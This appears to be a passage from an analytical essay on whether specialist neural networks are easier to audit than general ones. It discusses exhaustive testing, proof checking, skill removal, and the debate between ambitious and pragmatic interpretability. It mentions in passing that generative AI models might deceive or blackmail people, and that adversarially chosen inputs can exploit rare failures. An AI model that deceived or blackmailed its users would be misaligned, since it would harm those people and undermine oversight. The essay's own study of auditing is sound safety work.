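*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) doubts that generality is desirable, partly because general systems are harder to audit. It borrows an argument from software engineering that if engineers divide a complex system into modules with clearly described jobs, they can test each module on its own, or even prove it correct. Its example is SHA-256, a function that computes a short fingerprint of a file. People have been able to study SHA-256 thoroughly for decades because it does only one thing. But people designed SHA-256 step by step, whereas training a network for a narrow job doesn't produce a description of the steps. The paper also calls a system specialised if it offers outsiders only a few services,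 and notes that such a system may still be extremely complex inside. A system that only recommends content, for instance, may have trillions of parameters.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes building advanced AI as a collection of task-focused services instead of one general agent. He thinks it would be unwise to plan on these services being readable, because "Opacity is the norm, and interpretability is the exception". His argument rests on what engineers can control from outside. A system can't reveal information that was absent from its inputs during training and use, and pressure to save compute tends to remove skills that the task doesn't need. Engineers can also test components separately.

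The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) says in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything* that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and Waymo's driving systems won't deceive or blackmail anyone, because their operating parameters are much narrower than those of generative AI. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues for stopping short of artificial general intelligence and building other kinds of AI instead. The chapter *Engineering the future* counts systems that are "capable but narrow and very controllable (like AlphaGo)" among the least problematic, and says that an autonomous system needs guarantees, each consisting of a probability and a reason to believe it.

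In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) rely on mathematical proof for both narrow and general systems. They expect that powerful systems with proofs of safety will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of networks such as language models look "far too messy" to verify easily. Instead, they want AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that a computer can verify.

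### Checking answers instead of reading weights

The best argument for the claim is that a specialist model's behaviour is easier to test. CFG's *We have no Science of safe AI* notes that general-purpose models are hard to test across all their possible uses. A specialist model has only one or a few uses, and its answers are often easy to check.

An auditor can measure the exact accuracy of the network that adds modulo 113 by running it on all 12,769 pairs of numbers, whether it uses the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm or an unknown one. Running every input also established the accuracy of all 100 networks that compose symmetries of five objects, in 2.2 seconds per network, although Wu and colleagues' explanation fitted only 55 of them.

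A short program can check whether any move in Othello is legal, even though nobody can list every possible game. Suppose an auditor has Othello-GPT predict three billion moves in random games. The network has 25.3 million parameters, so this takes roughly 8 × 10¹⁶ multiplications, which one modern AI chip can do in less than a day. At the measured error rate of 0.01%, the auditor would find about 300,000 positions in which the network's first choice is illegal. The auditor would then have a list of failures and a very precise error rate, even though researchers still can't explain why the network makes illegal moves.

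The same program can check every move while the network is in use and block the illegal ones. Tegmark and Omohundro extend this idea to much more capable systems. They would require even an inscrutable AI to prove that each action it recommends is safe, and a simple program would check the proof. For MetaMath, a formal system for mathematical proofs, such a checker takes only 300 lines of Python. The auditor then has to trust the checker and the definition of safety, but not the network.

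A program that checks modular sums can also compute them, and a program that checks Othello moves can list the legal ones, so neither job needs a network. Behavioural audits are most valuable when answers are hard to find but easy to check, as with mathematical proofs or timetables without clashes. A proof checker would reject every wrong proof from a specialist model, even if the model were completely opaque.

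### Tasks without an answer key

Many useful specialist models have neither a short list of inputs nor a program that marks their answers.

| Task | Can someone list every input? | How to tell whether the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Adding modulo 113 | Yes, 12,769 pairs | A one-line program |
| Finding legal Othello moves | No | A short program |
| Choosing the best chess move | No | The rules settle what is legal, but in most positions nobody can prove which move is best |
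| Predicting a protein's shape | No, there are over 10¹³⁰ possible chains of 100 amino acids | A laboratory measurement |
| Forecasting tomorrow's weather | No | Wait until tomorrow |
| Predicting the next token of a Python file | No | Compare with the file, although other continuations may be just as good |

Narrowness still helps with most of these tasks. A weather model makes one kind of prediction, which forecasters can compare with decades of records. That's a much clearer test than anyone has for a chatbot. But the records contain few extreme events and no unprecedented ones, so the test is weakest where a mistake could do the most damage. *Engineering the future* acknowledges that narrowness may similarly leave systems with exploitable weaknesses or cause them to fail in unusual cases.

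Marcus is probably right that AlphaFold won't blackmail anyone, but that doesn't help a chemist decide whether to trust its prediction for an unusual protein. In his other example, self-driving cars, nobody can list every scene a car might encounter.

Proof doesn't avoid this difficulty, because a proof needs a precise statement of what the system should do, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that some tasks are too complicated for anyone to write one. A formal specification is itself a program that decides whether another program does the job, and for recommending content, drafting emails or translating, that program may be impossibly long. Each task in the six cases can be stated in a sentence, so a vague task can't be why those networks are hard to explain. An auditor of a translation model would also have to deal with a task that is hard to specify.

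### Abilities outside the task

Some audits are meant to establish what a model can't do. Drexler's argument works well for this with Othello-GPT. The model's training data contained only lists of moves, and its only possible outputs are the 60 playable squares, so an auditor can conclude without looking inside it that it won't write a phishing email.

Michaud and colleagues point out that developers today typically make a specialist by training a general model further on one domain. The general model has already seen a great deal of unrelated information, so Drexler's premise that this information was absent no longer holds.

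Michaud and colleagues also show why developers might need broad training even when they want only a narrow skill. In their artificial task, four control bits at the start of a string select groups of four bits further along, and the network has to determine whether the selected groups contain an odd number of 1s. It has to check four bits when one control bit is on and 16 when all four are on. When the researchers trained 40 networks on the 16-bit version alone, none learned it within two billion examples. When they also included the four easier versions, 27 of the 40 learned it, typically within 200 million examples. The networks probably learn to check each group first and then combine the four results. However, the researchers call the task "fairly contrived" and note that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad collection of text.

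Unwanted skills can be hard to remove after training. In another experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of such tasks, then removed as many neurons as they could while preserving one 9-bit skill. They could often still recover some of the other family's 9-bit skill, though this varied a lot between random starts. They then trained the intact network further on the wanted skill, with a penalty that pushes all the weights of unneeded neurons towards zero. After that, they couldn't recover the unwanted skill, however many neurons they removed.

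The researchers also cut down Llama-3.2-1B, a language model from Meta, to specialise it in Python code. After some retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python. This suggests that the model has no separate set of Python neurons, or at least none that their importance score could find. They didn't test the smaller models outside Python, so the experiment doesn't show which other abilities remained. An auditor would have to test for each ability of concern, much as with a general model.

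### Where rare failures could go unseen

One argument against the claim is that in all six cases, researchers could state the task exactly and compute the right answers, but this didn't tell them how the networks worked. For example, two teams knew the right answer for all 14,400 pairs of reorderings and still described different algorithms.

Knowing that a model performs only one narrow task isn't enough to determine which procedure it uses. That matters when a requirement concerns the procedure itself. For example, a hospital might require a model that reads chest X-rays to base its answer on the lungs, not on marks that identify the scanner. If one scanner serves mostly seriously ill patients, a model that relies on the marks could do very well on the hospital's own images and fail elsewhere.

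A partial explanation may not settle whether a model uses a forbidden cue, because the cue could be in the unexplained part. It may not rule out rare failures either, especially if somebody chooses the inputs deliberately. Sampling results don't apply to inputs chosen that way, and the compact proofs for networks that read 20 numbers allow many failures that such a person could exploit. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability research.

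However, there is only indirect evidence that unexplained remainders hide serious failures. In the six cases, researchers found ordinary mistakes but no dangerous behaviour hidden in a remainder, and they didn't plant any to test whether their explanations would expose it. A large remainder is a reason to be uncertain about a network, but it isn't evidence of a fault.

The same caution applies to missing proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a computer system's safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. This may be right about proofs that exist in principle, but such a proof may be impossible for anyone to find or finish. For example, running a network on every list of 20 numbers would be a proof that nobody could finish. For many of the networks that compose symmetries, an auditor would have had a useless proof even though the network was correct.

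### How much explanation an audit needs

Few people have worked on these networks, so slow progress may mostly reflect a lack of effort. Nanda, for instance, needed only about 20 hours to find the linear representation of the board in Othello-GPT. Tegmark and Omohundro expect much faster progress once powerful AI systems do the interpreting, and they propose a benchmark to measure it. Each item would pair a known algorithm, such as a method for sorting lists, with a network trained on its outputs, and the task would be to recover the algorithm or an equivalent one from the network. The closest work so far is a 2024 study in which Michaud and others automatically translated 32 of 62 small recurrent networks into programs. Nobody has published a solution to ARC's challenge in the nine months it has been open to everyone, but that is a short time, and it isn't clear how many people have seriously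 tried.

A more persuasive reply is that an audit usually needs answers to particular questions, not a full explanation. Suppose a network that finds the largest number in a list must not depend on the list's order. An auditor can shuffle lists, or remove the part of the attention scores that depends on position, and see whether the answers change. Gross and colleagues found that this part hardly matters. Neither test requires explaining how the network fits 64 numbers into 32 dimensions. The hospital could similarly erase the scanner marks and see whether the diagnoses change.

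This works for cues that somebody has thought of. If the model instead relies on how patients from one ward lie on the table, erasing the marks won't reveal it. A full explanation could reveal cues the auditor hadn't considered. Redwood Research, for example, noticed the bracket network's check on the first bracket only because an earlier explanation failed a test.

Developers can also make auditing easier by training networks to be readable. The penalty that Michaud and colleagues used made the network sparser and also removed an unwanted skill. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers have much smaller circuits than ordinary ones, though they require much more computation.

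Tegmark and Omohundro propose going further by replacing the trained network with a verified program. A proof about the program doesn't cover the original network, but only the program would be used. They argue that neural networks are powerful because they learn well, so a verified program could replace them after training with no loss of performance. That seems plausible for binary addition. For forecasting or translation, nobody has shown that a program short enough to verify would perform as well, and for translation it isn't clear what to prove.

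### The dispute between ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Researchers disagree about whether to pursue full explanations. Barez and colleagues describe ambitious interpretability as work towards complete mechanistic understanding, and pragmatic interpretability as safety work built around proxy tasks. A proxy task is a measurable stand-in for a safety problem, such as detecting errors in cases where the right answers are known. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Nanda, adopted the pragmatic approach in late 2025. A few weeks later, ARC published AlgZoo and presented AlgZoo's networks as test cases for any ambitious approach.

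The 432-parameter network shows how the two sides might judge an audit. Suppose its error rate on random lists must be at most 5%. The true rate is about 4.7%, so a test on 50,000 lists would usually show that the network passes. The test takes about 145 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. A pragmatic auditor could reasonably stop there. Reading the network's internals would be worthwhile only if it helped to answer a question that testing couldn't, or answered it with less work. By this standard, the probes that detect illegal moves in Othello-GPT aren't useful for auditing that network, because a program that knows the rules detects them better.

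ARC would not count the 50,000 runs as an explanation and would want a mechanistic estimate that matches sampling. Such an estimate would add little to an audit of ordinary error rates. It would matter if a large network had to have a failure rate below one in a trillion, because testing would take too long.

ARC and the pragmatists are closer than their labels suggest. ARC says that partial success in applications such as estimating the probability of rare events could bring "pragmatic wins". They seem to differ more about what to do until networks are fully understood. ARC argues that language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so fully understanding the AlgZoo networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models. A pragmatist could accept this and conclude that, since nobody fully understands a network with 432 parameters, safety work shouldn't wait for full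 understanding.

For most requirements for a specialist model, the pragmatic standard looks sufficient. It is weakest for failures too rare to sample and for inputs an adversary chooses, because a method that works on a proxy task may not work on them. But the ambitious side has no method for those cases yet either, except on the smallest or simplest networks. ARC's estimates also wouldn't necessarily help the hospital, which needs to know the model's procedure as well as its accuracy.

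### Which audit questions narrowness makes easier

In many industries, developers collect the answers to an audit in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) requires "a meaningful treatment of safety" for both narrow and general-purpose AI. Some parts of a safety case are much easier to make for a narrow system, while others are about as hard as for a general-purpose one.

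| Question | Does narrowness help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is every answer correct? | Yes, for some tasks | The auditor can run every input, or a program can check each answer in use |
| How often does the model fail in ordinary use? | Yes | There is one kind of answer to score and a limited range of conditions to sample |
| What could a fault damage? | Yes | Engineers can restrict the model's inputs, outputs and permissions |
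| Does the model have abilities outside its task? | Yes, if developers trained it only on task data | A model made from a general one may keep other abilities |
| Does it use a particular piece of information? | Somewhat | The task suggests what to look for, such as a board |
| Does it rely on a cue that nobody has thought of? | Hardly | The task description doesn't determine the procedure |
| Are there rare failures among untested inputs? | Hardly, unless a program can check each answer | Sampling misses them, and proofs are often too weak |
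| Will it work on inputs unlike those in training? | Hardly | Good results on familiar inputs don't settle this, as the bracket networks showed |

The cases give mixed evidence on whether an auditor can find a particular piece of information in a network. Because Othello has a board, Li and colleagues knew what to look for and could compare their probes' outputs with the true position of every disc. Even so, their choice of labels kept them from seeing that the network represents the board linearly. An auditor of a protein or weather model may not know which quantities the network tracks, and may have no correct values to compare with its activations.
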